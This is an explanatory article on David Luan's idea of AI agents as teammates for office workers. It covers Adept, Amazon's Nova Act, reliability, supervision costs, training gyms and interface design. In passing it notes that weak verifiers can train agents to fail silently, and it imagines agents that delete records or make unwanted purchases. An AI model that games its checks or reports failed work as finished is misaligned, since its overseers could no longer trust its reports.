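# David Luan on AI agents as teammates in knowledge work

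## David Luan, Adept, Amazon and the idea of an AI teammate

David Luan is an AI researcher who has argued since 2022 that AI will enter office work as a teammate. He expects each worker to have software that takes over whole tasks, so that the worker spends more of the day deciding what needs doing. In 2022 he co-founded Adept, a startup that built this kind of software, and from December 2024 to February 2026 he led Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) lab in San Francisco.

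Most of what Luan has said on the subject comes from two long interviews. The first is Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a podcast episode from March 2024, when he was running Adept. The second is Alex Heath's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. He was describing his own products in both, so the interviews are good evidence of what he thinks but weaker evidence of how well the products work.

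### Agents, knowledge work and computer use

Luan defines an agent as a system that takes a goal and correctly completes a workflow of many steps, in as few steps as possible. He complained to Latent Space that people were using the word for chatbots and for any program in which a model calls other software. He explained the difference to Heath with an example from drug discovery. If a researcher asks ChatGPT for something that binds to a particular receptor, it finds and summarizes the published science and suggests a few things to try. An agent would connect to the laboratory's machines, read the literature, choose an experiment, run it, look at the result and try again until it had reached the goal. Luan described this as the promise of agents, and said the products people could try at the time were slow and failed about one time in three.

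Most of what he wants agents to do is much duller than drug discovery. Knowledge work is work with information, usually on a computer, such as keeping accounts, booking travel or updating a patient's record. Luan told Heath that he builds "normcore agents" for this sort of job, and he listed registering doctors and nurses as one use. He gave no details, but such a job would go roughly as follows. A clinic hires a nurse and has to enter the nurse on a registration site. Someone in the office gives the agent that goal and the nurse's file. A chatbot with the same request would explain how to fill in the form, whereas the agent fills it in. It opens the site, finds the box for the licence number, copies the number across, picks the right specialty from a menu, attaches a certificate, goes to the next page and finally checks that a confirmation has appeared.

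The agent in this example works through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would, which is usually called computer use. The alternative is an API, which lets one program send commands directly to another. APIs are easier for a model to handle, and Luan's agents use them where they exist. But he told Latent Space that almost nothing you want to do on your computer has an API for every step. He compared computer use to the case for humanoid robots, which can work in buildings designed for people. An agent that can use a screen can likewise work in software that nobody has rebuilt for it. Another benefit is that people's ordinary use of computers becomes training data.

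The drawback is that the model has to interpret images well. Luan said that around the start of 2023 there were hardly any models combining text and images that Adept could use, and that most research on such models relied on photographs ("cat and dog photos"). Adept therefore built its own training data from charts, tables, invoices, receipts, PDFs and software screens. It also found that in a fair share of failures, the model had picked the right action but the system for carrying it out was unreliable.

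### From language models to Adept

Luan started Dextro in college, which made software for recognising what was happening in video. Axon acquired it and made him a director of AI. He then joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and led engineering. By his own account, he ran the research and engineering teams from 2017 to mid-2020, when OpenAI developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Latent Space's hosts give his title as vice president of engineering, while CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* lists him as director of engineering. He gave the GPT-2 demonstration at the last meeting before Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

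After that he led the language-model effort at Google, which trained a model called PaLM. He came away convinced that OpenAI had got ahead of Google because it concentrated its computing on a few big bets. In his account, Google's researchers traded credits for computing time, and anyone who wanted a very large training run had to talk 19 or 20 colleagues out of doing their own work. He gives the same reasoning for his move to Amazon.

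Adept began in January 2022. Luan told Heath that language models at the time were "really good at talking but could not take action", and that he could not imagine this not mattering. He calls Adept the first startup to focus on agents. "Agents" was not yet an established name for a product category, and the founders tried "large action models" and "action transformers" before others settled on the term. Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune, in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, that Adept had $65 million in initial funding and that its founders included Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar. Both were among the Google researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A round of $350 million followed in 2023, at a valuation above $1 billion according to LittleSis' *David Luan*, a profile in a database of business and political connections.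 The total is $420 million in the Latent Space interview and $450 million in Luan's later recollection.

In September 2022 Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that operated a web browser. It searched for a house on the property site Redfin and worked in Google Sheets. Many people took Adept for a research lab or a maker of open models, because that was the work the public saw. In 2024 Luan described it as a company that sold to businesses. It offered no API and no app to download. It set up agents to which a customer's employees could delegate large workflows they performed every day. One of these workflows ended with a truck driving to a physical location, so Adept had a strong reason to care about errors. Luan said Adept could not take on any more customers that quarter.

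### The Amazon deal and Nova Act

Three months later, in June 2024, Amazon hired Luan, four other co-founders (Augustus Odena, Kelsey Szot, Maxwell Nye and Erich Elsen) and other Adept employees. It also licensed Adept's agent technology, models and datasets. Adept continued with its remaining staff. Heath calls this a "reverse acquihire", in which a large company takes the team and the technology without formally buying the firm, and so avoids a merger review. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly looked into the deal that year, according to GeekWire.

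Luan explains the Amazon deal by the cost of computing. He saw four research problems left on the way to AGI, each needing a computer cluster that cost tens of billions of dollars, and he agreed with Heath that Adept's $450 million was "chump change" by comparison. Adept could have stayed independent by selling small models to businesses or by helping them deploy agents built on somebody else's model, but neither option appealed to him. This is a little hard to reconcile with what he told Latent Space in the spring of 2024, when he said that Adept was an enterprise company, not a research lab, and that firms focused on agents would be safe from the spending race in general-purpose models. Perhaps he had changed his mind about how far an agent company could get with modestly sized models. Heath asked whether he had foreseen the rising costs when he made the deal, and Luan said they were one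 of the biggest reasons for it.

The San Francisco lab opened in December 2024 with the Adept team as its core. In Amazon's announcement, Luan and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel said it would build agents that act "in the digital and physical worlds" and promised to keep the team small so that each researcher would have more computing power.

Its first major release was Nova Act, a model and toolkit that developers use to build agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Amazon released it as a research preview in March 2025 and made it generally available through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, that December. Luan told Heath that the travel company Navan used it to automate bookings behind the scenes, and that other firms had turned 93-step software-testing routines into a single script. The lab's technology also worked inside Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant. When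 a user with a broken toilet asks for a plumber, the assistant opens a browser on a remote machine and finds one through the listings site Thumbtack.

Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving Amazon. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had chances to take on more there, but that with AGI so close he had decided to "spend 100% of my time on teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". He named Hertz, 1Password and Amazon's shopping site as users of Nova Act, and said he had "a bet for what's next" but did not describe it. GeekWire found that four of the five Adept co-founders who had gone to Amazon, including Luan, had left by then.

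The lab's San Francisco site lasted five months longer. On 22 July 2026 Amazon confirmed to Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that it was "eliminating some roles" in its AGI organisation, and that same week it confirmed that it would close the site. The team had reached about 80 people at its peak. GeekWire reported that research on frontier models would continue under Abbeel and that Nova Act was still available to AWS customers. Amazon said it was making the cuts to focus more sharply on customers' priorities. That explanation gives little indication of whether it had lost faith in agents as teammates.

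Luan's last public statement of his views on work is the February post. He has not said publicly how whatever he is now building relates to the teammate idea.

### The universal teammate

The phrase dates from Adept's first months. "You can think of it as a universal teammate," Luan told Kahn in July 2022. He suggested deciding what the software should be able to do by imagining one more person on your team and considering what you would "shamelessly" ask of them.

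Adept's demonstration at the time was modest. A user typed a request for the name and population of every country, and the software pulled them from a database into a table. The user asked for a bar chart, which came out far too crowded, then for only the six largest countries, and then complained that the labels along the bottom were hard to read. The software tilted the labels without being told to. Here it resembled a colleague, because it worked out a fix from a vague complaint. Luan called the general direction climbing "the ladder of abstraction". Vaswani hoped a user would one day be able to ask how the company was losing customers and get back a finished report, with no further instructions.

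In March 2024, Luan told Latent Space that in a couple of years everyone would have an AI teammate to which they could delegate arbitrary tasks. He now also expected people to use it as a sounding board. He thought every job would change from mostly carrying things out to mostly asking "what should I be doing and why", as the people who did the work became supervisors of agents.

In August 2025 Luan told Heath that he was excited about building "a universal teammate for every knowledge worker". He had used almost the same words in 2022, but then "universal teammate" described one startup's product and the range of things a user might ask of it. In 2025 he was proposing it as the proper goal for the whole field, in place of the goal that OpenAI had when he worked there.

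### Luan's definition of AGI

OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could outperform humans at economically valuable tasks. In 2024, Luan objected to definitions that involve replacing people, largely because he did not expect that to happen. He also thought this one contained a hidden assumption about what role people would have. In 2025, he objected more to the definition's lack of ambition. He considered it an interesting and "almost doomer" goal for 2018 that the field had since moved well past.

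These points are reasonable as comments on a goal but weaker as criticism of OpenAI's definition, which only sets a level of performance. A system could reach that level and still work beside people if their employers wanted it to.

Luan's definition, which he gave to Latent Space, was "a model that can do anything a human can do on a computer". Like OpenAI's, it is a test of capability, though it leaves out physical work and requires the model only to match humans, not outperform them. Even if a model could do every task that an accountant does on a computer, that would not settle whether the accountant keeps the job.

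In the version he gave Heath in 2025, which includes a person, the milestone is a model that can "help a human do anything they want to do on a computer". Luan had already used both versions in the 2024 conversation, so the difference does not reflect a change of heart between Adept and Amazon. Ten minutes after giving the capability definition, he was asked what Adept was. He began to describe an agent "that can do", broke off, and restarted with one that can "basically help humans do anything a human does on a computer". Later in the same conversation he spoke of AGI itself as helping people do things on computers. He seems to have held both ideas throughout and moved between them without much concern for the difference.

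The difference may not have mattered to his research. Both versions tie AGI to the computer, which he valued because software can be simulated and a model can practise in the simulation. This was the basis of his later training work at Amazon. Both versions also emphasise usefulness. When Heath mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now thought of AGI as a model that can improve itself, Luan answered that this was interesting to a scientist, "but to what end, right?"

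The difference matters a good deal to a worker, and the word "help" is less specific than it appears. It can mean suggesting a formula for a spreadsheet or producing the whole set of accounts overnight. A model that can help with anything a person wants, including jobs that person would rather hand over entirely, needs more or less the capability in the first definition. The second definition adds an intention about use. It also leaves open who the human is, who could be a bookkeeper who wants the month's invoices finished or an employer who wants them finished without a bookkeeper.

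## How workers would supervise agents, and what changed at Amazon

Luan's second definition of AGI includes a human, and in 2024 he described that human's role as supervision. Latent Space's hosts asked him whether people still watched Adept's agents and stepped in, or whether the truck in his example simply showed up. Luan said that the people who did these jobs were the most excited about the product. He said they kept their jobs but became supervisors, and no longer did all of the work by hand, "including the shitty rote stuff".

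### The supervision loop

In *Head of Amazon AGI Lab David Luan on DeepSeek's Significance*, a February 2025 episode of the Unsupervised Learning podcast, Luan said that an early use of Adept's software was processing invoices. An accounts clerk, for example, might have 100 of them to enter.

The clerk states the goal in ordinary language, along with any company rules for the job. The agent works out the steps and runs on many invoices at once, where the clerk would have entered them one at a time. The clerk can click on any run to see its trajectory, the sequence of steps the agent took. Luan told Latent Space that "a good chunk of the time" a failed run breaks off instead of producing a wrong result, and the system registers this. The clerk finishes these exceptions. Luan said that workers in this position become troubleshooters who take on the harder cases and get much more done.

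This still falls short of the job Luan had in mind, which was mostly deciding what to do and why. The clerk sets the goal and the rules at the start, but after that, finishing broken invoice runs still means entering invoices, and the ones left are more awkward. The loop frees up time, and if the employer allows it, the clerk could use that time to think about, for example, why one supplier's bills are always wrong.

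### Why Adept wanted people involved

Luan described Adept as "an augmentation company", partly on principle, which he did not expand on, and partly for a commercial reason. A company that sets out to augment workers will always be selling help with tasks that are a little too hard for its model, so its customers' staff have to oversee the agent, clarify what they meant and correct it. The company trains on these corrections, which show how a competent person handles something the model can't yet do. As the model improves, customers give it harder tasks and their staff correct it on those. Luan called this a data flywheel. He thought it would force a company to improve its AI faster than a rival that promised a "lights off" service with nobody involved. Adept also collected the tasks that customers wanted done but its agents failed, and used them as its tests.

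The argument is clever because it gives even an indifferent company a reason to keep people. But for any given task, that reason lasts only until the model has learned it. Once the model has learned invoices from a clerk's corrections, the company no longer needs the clerk's help to train it on them. It needs someone who is good at the next task, and that may be a different person. Latent Space's notes on the episode support this reading. They summarise a scheme Adept presented in 2023, in which "AI enabled employees" were the way to reach the highest level, an "AI Employee".

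### Reliability over a long workflow

How much supervision agents need depends on their reliability, the share of whole workflows they complete correctly. In August 2025, Luan told Heath that typical agents managed about 60%, that several businesses using Nova Act were seeing 95% or more, and that the target was 99%. He did not explain how these figures were measured. Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*, a post by his lab, gives a lower figure of "90%+" for early business customers. Luan also described the 93-step workflow to Heath as software testing, but in the post the 93 steps come from a single instruction to register people for public benefits, in a project for a company called Alvee Health.

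Even rare mistakes can ruin many runs of a workflow that long. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the run. Then the chance of completing all 93 steps is *p*⁹³, which is about 39% when *p* is 99%. To get 95% of runs right, the agent needs to succeed on about 99.945% of steps, or make one mistake in roughly 1,800.

The same calculation shows how far apart Luan's figures are. An agent that completes 60% of 93-step runs already gets about 99.45% of its steps right. To reach 95%, it has to make about ten times fewer mistakes per step, and the 99% target requires another fivefold cut. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, which makes these targets somewhat easier to reach, and Amazon lists recovery from mistakes among Nova Act's improvements. Still, the calculation helps explain why the lab put so much work into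 tiny actions such as picking a date or opening a menu. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes drilling agents in these "atomic behaviors" until they succeed every time.

### The cost of checking

Suppose the clerk has 100 tasks that each take 10 minutes by hand, or 1,000 minutes in all (the times are invented). If the agent is 95% reliable and every failed run stops visibly, the clerk has five exceptions to finish, which takes 50 minutes. If a failed run can look like a successful one, the clerk has to check all 100 tasks. At two minutes per check, that adds 200 minutes and brings the total to 250.

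| Reliability | Failures always stop visibly | Failures can be silent, so the clerk checks every run |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 95% | 50 minutes | 250 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 210 minutes |

Even the slowest of these takes less than 1,000 minutes. But in the right-hand column, going from 95% to 99% saves only 40 minutes, because by then most of the work is checking. The exceptions are also likely to be harder than average, so 50 minutes is probably too low.

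This makes Luan's remark about failed runs one of the most important claims in his account, and "a good chunk of the time" isn't enough to support it. If four of the five failures stop visibly, the clerk has 96 runs that look finished, one of which is wrong, and can't tell which without checking. Checking them all takes 192 minutes and catches one error, which is worth doing only if the error would do more harm than losing about three hours of the clerk's time.

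Luan's own examples are of failures that do damage. He told Latent Space that if a workflow that ended with sending out a truck worked only 60% of the time, Adept would be wasting money and sending "poor truck drivers going places". An agent that sends a truck to the wrong place has failed without stopping. In the Unsupervised Learning interview, he imagined an agent that deleted a third of a customer's entries in QuickBooks, the accounting program, one time in seven, and said nobody would use it again. These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents mostly fail harmlessly, though he may have meant only Adept's agents.

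Software can do some of the checking, as Antje Barth, one of Luan's colleagues at the lab, discussed in a 2026 SuperDataScience podcast episode, *Reinforcement Learning for Agents, with Amazon AGI Labs’ Antje Barth*. If the task is to schedule a meeting, a program can confirm that the meeting is in the calendar. Barth added that checking gets trickier when a task has no end state that is easy to verify. Registering a nurse falls somewhere in between, because a confirmation page proves that the form went through but not that the agent copied the right licence number.

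### Whether people keep up

The best evidence on how people cope with checking comes from programming, where AI has already multiplied the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

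To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they began using AI tools. They then compared that change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI led to an increase of about 1.5 times for a given developer.

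The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. These are company-wide trends, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the output estimates.

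The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, but reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give and to have looked at the remaining pull requests less closely.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. In terms of the 100 tasks, the company moved from the right-hand column towards the left by having people check less, without any harm that could be measured. Conditions were also favourable, with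 unlimited AI budgets and engineers who are used to reviewing each other's work. An accounts department has less practice at reviewing, although an invoice is quicker to check than code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it.

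Barth told SuperDataScience about once checking AI-written code line by line, but now being "really kind of just the supervisor", unable to read every line and relying on automated tests. Barth was using Luan's word for a job that involves much less inspection. Barth expected people to check agents that operate websites less closely too, as trust in them grew. Nova Act already lets a customer run the same form-filling job a thousand times in parallel, with a detailed record of each run. Checking those records at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours.

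### From imitation to training gyms

At Amazon, Luan planned to change how agents learn so that they would make fewer mistakes and need less checking. Language models first learn by imitation, which researchers call behavioural cloning. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict what comes next. In 2024 Luan called this a "giant shortcut", because the model doesn't have to rediscover what people have already written down.

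By February 2025 he was putting more weight on the drawback. He told Unsupervised Learning that a model trained this way is liable to "go off the rails" in situations it has never seen. That August he explained to Heath that a model that copies people learns what usually comes next but not why, whereas an agent has to learn what its actions lead to. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, he said you wouldn't teach an agent tennis by having it spend 99% of its time watching videos of the game.

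The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Luan's lab did this in training gyms, which are simulated versions of workplace software such as accounting programs, medical record systems and design tools. In the accounting gym, the model repeatedly proposes a goal, such as calculating the depreciation on some equipment, tries to reach it, and earns a reward if the answer is right. Luan called the method self-play, after the way Google's DeepMind trained systems to master the board game Go by having them play against themselves.

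The comparison with Go is loose. Go has an opponent and a clear winner, and accounting software has neither, so developers have to build their own way to judge the agent's work. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* explains that each task needs a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent actually paid the bill or filled in the right fields. If the verifier rewards runs that only look successful, it trains the agent to fail silently.

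The lab considers "buy a shirt" a poor practice task because it is so vague. A request for the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M is better, since the agent has to search, filter and compare prices. The lab also concentrates practice on tasks that the model currently gets right about 30% to 70% of the time, because it learns little from those it always passes or always fails. The agent practices in simulation partly because a half-trained agent on the real web might delete data or buy something for $5,000.

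Luan told Unsupervised Learning that models are better at judging whether they have done a good job than at doing it, so grading could extend to tasks without a simple right answer, such as legal work. If that holds in the office, an agent could flag more of its own bad runs, which would make his 2024 claim about failures more plausible. But developers can look up the correct final state in a gym, while in a real company often nobody knows it until a customer complains. Real software also fails in ways that a simulation may leave out. *From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026), a talk by a researcher at the lab, describes an agent that can submit an expense claim in a test environment but goes wrong when its login session expires.

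### What the gyms do to the case for augmentation

In the Unsupervised Learning interview, Luan said he was waiting for the point when he could give an agent in training any task, come back days later and find it 100% reliable. The agent would have to get there by itself, without humans adding another five points of reliability. He still saw a use for human data in showing a model the basics of a task and in teaching it what good and bad look like when a task is fuzzy. But he said that making a model slightly better at something it can already more or less do was "going to be the job of RL", rather than of large amounts of human labelling.

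That last kind of help is close to what supervisors provided in Adept's flywheel. In 2024 people were valuable to the company because they could correct the model on tasks slightly beyond its ability. The gyms also select tasks at the edge of the model's ability, but there a verifier does the correcting instead of a customer's employees. So as more of an agent's training takes place in simulation, Luan's commercial reason for keeping people involved weakens. His reason of principle is unaffected, but his case for keeping them involved now depends more on it.

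This was a change of emphasis more than a change of mind. Luan told Latent Space in 2024 that he wanted both self-play and demonstrations from highly competent people, and that it would be hard to reach AGI at full speed without some of each. In 2025 he was still telling Heath that agents need "lots and lots of people doing reliable multistep workflows". He counted Amazon's internal teams, which do nearly every kind of office work, as one of its advantages. However, a person can supply this sort of data just by doing the job while a computer records it, which gives the company no reason to have the same person supervise the agent afterwards.

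Some of his colleagues kept a stronger version of the old argument. In the talk *Useful General Intelligence*, Danielle Perszyk (2025), a cognitive scientist at the lab, held that AI should complement people, not replace or replicate them. Perszyk warned that "automation doesn't always lead to augmentation", and gave the example of autocomplete shutting down people's thinking. Perszyk also argued that better models would require data from people and agents working together, and that people would only provide it if the products were useful. This is recognisably the Adept flywheel. Unlike recording people at work, it requires the person to be there with the agent. Amazon's post likewise lists planning and error recovery "with human input" among the problems the lab still wanted to solve.

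Bryan Silverthorn, who led the lab after Luan left, told Amazon's news site that businesses would trust an agent with more when someone was watching it, and that the lab's next challenge was to remove that difference. The same article describes future agents that companies "onboard like teammates" and that can tell when to ask for help. A person working with such an agent would still set its goals and answer its questions, but would spend much less time watching it than the supervisor Luan described in 2024.

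## Why Luan thinks chat will not remain the main interface

Luan thinks a chat window would be a poor way for people to set an agent's goals and answer its questions. He has said so since at least March 2024, though he gave one reason at Adept and a different one at Amazon.

### What a company learns from chat

Luan told Latent Space in 2024 that he was seeing some pushback against "the tyranny of chatbots as form factor" (the form in which people use a product). He sympathised because a product's form changes what data its makers can collect from users' feedback.

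Luan didn't give an example of this, but suppose a chatbot tells a clerk to put the wrong tax code on an invoice. The clerk may complain, or may look up the right code and say nothing. If an agent enters the wrong code on the invoice and the clerk types over it, the company can record the screen, the mistake and the correction. Adept's plan to learn from its customers' staff depended on records like that.

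When the hosts asked Luan for a closing rant, he chose "not just chatbots" and said that "Amelia" had already made the case better than he had. He meant the designer Amelia Wattenberger, whose conference talk one of the hosts had recommended. In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, Wattenberger complains that an empty text box, unlike a glove, gives no clue to what it is for. In her longest example, she asks ChatGPT to improve a paragraph of Thoreau's *Walden*, then to make the language more active. Each time she gets a whole new paragraph and has to compare the versions line by line to see what changed. She wants a "working buffer", a draft that stays in place while both the user and the model edit it.

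Her goal differs slightly from Luan's, though. She is happy to automate rote work, but she warns of a "no man's land" in which a machine does most of a task and a person still has to make decisions without controlling the outcome. A clerk who spends the day finishing what an agent couldn't might well end up there.

### Agents as a layer over today's software

Luan based his longer-term picture on Windows 3.1, Microsoft's system of the early 1990s. PCs then started up in DOS, where users typed commands at a prompt. One command opened Windows, a layer of icons and menus on top of the command line. Later, people started in Windows and used the command line only for programming tasks.

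He expected agents to follow the same course. In 2024 agents worked on top of ordinary applications, clicking through their windows or calling APIs. As people came to trust agents with more, he thought, the agent would become the usual way to use software and would generate an interface to suit the goal. Someone who wanted to chase late payments might get a list of eleven customers with a button beside each, and never see the accounting program. The program would still hold the official records or run a company's own workflows, but only power users with niche needs would open it.

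This is a reasonable argument that agents will become a layer on top of applications, but a much weaker argument against chat, because it leaves open what that layer will look like. One of the hosts imagined a user asking an agent to log a call in Salesforce, the sales software, without opening Salesforce. Luan liked the broader idea, but a user could make that request in a chat window. Pike makes a similar comparison in *Post-Chat UI*, but with chat itself in the place of the command line. Pike considers chat powerful but daunting, and thinks most products should keep it as a fallback.

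Greymatter's *Product-Led AI* (2024), a podcast episode hosted by a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, came out two months after the Latent Space interview. According to its description, Luan envisions AI that "functions almost invisibly below all software we use". The wording may not be his, and in the Windows analogy the agent sits above the software. Whether the agent sits above or below the software, much of the work would happen out of the user's sight. A year later, Luan was asking for nearly the opposite.

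### The iPad call and the shared canvas

In August 2025 Heath asked Luan whether consumers would start using agents through the browser, with an assistant beside the page that could act on it. The AI search company Perplexity was betting on this with its Comet browser. Luan replied that chatbots were "definitely not the long-term answer". He then narrowed the claim to chatbots "in the way we think about them today", and to systems that take actions.

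Luan illustrated the limits of chat with his father, a smart man who spent much of his career in a factory and often phones him for help with an iPad. Luan can't see the screen, so he has to ask whether the settings menu is open or what a switch is doing, then wait while his father finds it and describes it. He called chat "such a low bandwidth interface", meaning that too little information gets through. Luan is already a competent helper, and a smarter one would still be stuck, but seeing the screen might let even an ordinary helper fix the iPad in a minute.

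An agent that uses a computer can see what is on the screen, such as a settings menu, but its user often can't and has to rely on a description.

Luan wanted to change how people and AI work together. He called the usual arrangement "perpendicular", meaning that a person delegates something or asks a question and the AI reports back. In his view, the field had neglected a "parallel" arrangement, in which the user and the AI have "a shared canvas that they're jointly collaborating on". He thought anyone building a teammate for knowledge workers would want one, but he didn't describe a design.

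Chatbots and coding assistants happened to be two of the earliest product forms to find a market. While giving career advice at the end, Luan bet that within five years, by 2030, there would be "six to seven more" that looked obvious in hindsight. He didn't name any of them, so there isn't much to check yet. His forecast could also come true without chat shrinking, and he said in the same answer that both existing forms were "growing like crazy".

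### Correcting an expense report

When Greylock explained its investment in Adept in April 2022, it gave "submit an expense report for you" as an example of what the software would do. Suppose the finance department has sent a report back because the employee claimed $240 for a hotel in Denver, but $38 of that was breakfast, which needs its own line.

In chat, the employee asks the agent to fix the Denver report. The agent moves $38 from lodging to meals and reports the change. The employee remembers that the breakfast was with a client, which the company counts as entertainment, and tells the agent. The agent changes the category and asks for the guest's name, which entertainment expenses require. The employee replies, and the agent says the report is ready. The employee has now sent three messages without seeing the report, so if the agent put the wrong date on the new line, the employee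 won't find out until finance points it out.

On a shared canvas, the employee and the agent both work on the report, with the hotel bill open beside it. The agent splits the hotel line in two and marks the change. The employee uses the menu to change "meals" to "client entertainment". In response, the agent highlights an empty box for the guest's name. While filling it in, the employee notices that the date is wrong, corrects it, and submits the report.

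| | Chat | Shared canvas |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee sees | The agent's messages | The report, the bill and each edit as it happens |
| What the employee can change | The instructions | Any field in the report |
| What the agent sees | The report and the employee's messages | The report and the employee's edits |
| What the agent can change | The report | The report, while the employee is also working on it |

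The canvas also addresses Luan's concern from 2024, since the software's maker gets an exact record of two corrections. But the employee has to be present. That is fine for one awkward report, but a clerk processing 100 invoices at once can't share a canvas with the AI for each one. Luan wants workers to hand over much of their daily work and also to work jointly with the AI. The canvas may be best for planning and exceptions, with delegation for everything else, but he hasn't said how he would divide work between the two.

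### What Amazon released

Amazon designed Nova Act for developers to control through scripts, not through a chatbot or a shared canvas. Developers break a workflow into small commands, such as searching or checking out. They can attach finer instructions ("don't accept the insurance upsell") and write ordinary Python code between the commands. Once the script works, "there's no need to watch it perform each action", and the developer can run it without a visible browser window or on a schedule. In Amazon's demonstration, Nova Act ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday.

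Luan told GeekWire at the launch that the preview was "meant to be a way to engage developers". The later version was also aimed at developers. According to AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams*, they try out an agent in a playground, debug it in a code editor and then deploy it on AWS.

Amazon said it concentrated on small steps that worked reliably because agents with high-level goals still needed "constant human hovering and supervision". That is a fair reason to put off the canvas, but an employee whose expense report went through Nova Act might never see the agent. The lab's technology did reach consumers through Alexa+, but a voice assistant is still a chat interface in which users speak instead of typing.

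### Shared workspaces since 2025

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, presents an open-source prototype that comes closer to what Luan described. It has a chat panel on the left and a live browser on the right. In one example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work. The agent writes a plan in plain sentences, and the employee edits it to use the correct booking link and clarify the pick-up spot. The agent starts only after the employee accepts the plan. During the booking, the employee can click in the agent's browser to choose a different seat, and the agent hands over control at once. The employee enters the payment details and approves the booking, then can trace the agent's steps to check that it booked the right shuttle.

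Even here, the user and the agent take turns at the browser. When a user takes over, the interface prompts them to tell the agent about anything they change, so some of what happens on the canvas still has to pass through the chat panel. The designers had no clear signal for when the agent should interrupt, so they worked out a rule by trying the system. The agent can ask clarifying questions, but it asks for help only after other agents have failed. Users can run several tasks at once, and the researchers say the main limiting factor is people's ability to oversee them all.

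In September 2026 OpenAI added a shared workspace called Space to ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how users can turn a conversation into an editable document, called a Page, and work on it with colleagues. They can also leave a comment that assigns work to ChatGPT or to a Dot, OpenAI's name for its always-on agents. Shared spreadsheets, which would suit an expense report, were still to come. OpenAI first offered Space to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported its extension to the cheaper Plus plan in November.

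Shipper (2026) wrote the review *Vibe Check* in Space and found that a Dot could do anything in a document that its user could. But when a Dot worked on a Google Docs page through the browser, its edits "practically crawl in", because Google hadn't built Docs for agents. This complicates Luan's case for computer use, because a good shared canvas may require companies to rebuild their software for agents.

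Shipper also found Dots too buggy to recommend, with dropped messages and permission problems. The user and the Dot both got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in the user's browser or in a separate thread. Shipper kept using it anyway, mostly through one long chat.

### Chat as one layer among several

User figures for 2026 show no sign of people abandoning chat products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same event, adds that more than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and coding. That is about 3% of 1.2 billion.

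The smaller group has been growing very quickly, however. Codex alone had 1.6 million users in March, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). By June it had passed 5 million a week, and a fifth of those users were knowledge workers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). The September total includes ChatGPT Work, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures. All these numbers come from OpenAI, and they count people by product. ChatGPT now contains a canvas, so its user total is an increasingly poor measure of how many people are only chatting.

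There is some evidence that chat makes office work harder. *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, a March 2026 post by Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a study in which a small group of finance professionals used GPT-4o for a complex valuation. The researchers used the transcripts to estimate mental load at each turn. AI made people more productive, but its long answers and suggestions of new topics seemed to cancel some of the gain. Once a conversation became messy it stayed messy, and less experienced workers suffered most. Chat transcripts can show that chatting is tiring, but they can't show that a canvas would be less tiring.

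Mollick concluded that people want an agent that works on their own files and that they can reach "the way they talk to people". The post's main examples are agents that take instructions by text message. Mollick used a phone to ask Claude to check whether a graph in a presentation was up to date. Claude opened the file on Mollick's computer and, once it had a link to a newer version of the source paper, replaced the graph. Claude had also begun to generate interactive charts to suit a question, much as Luan predicted in 2024, but it displayed them inside the conversation.

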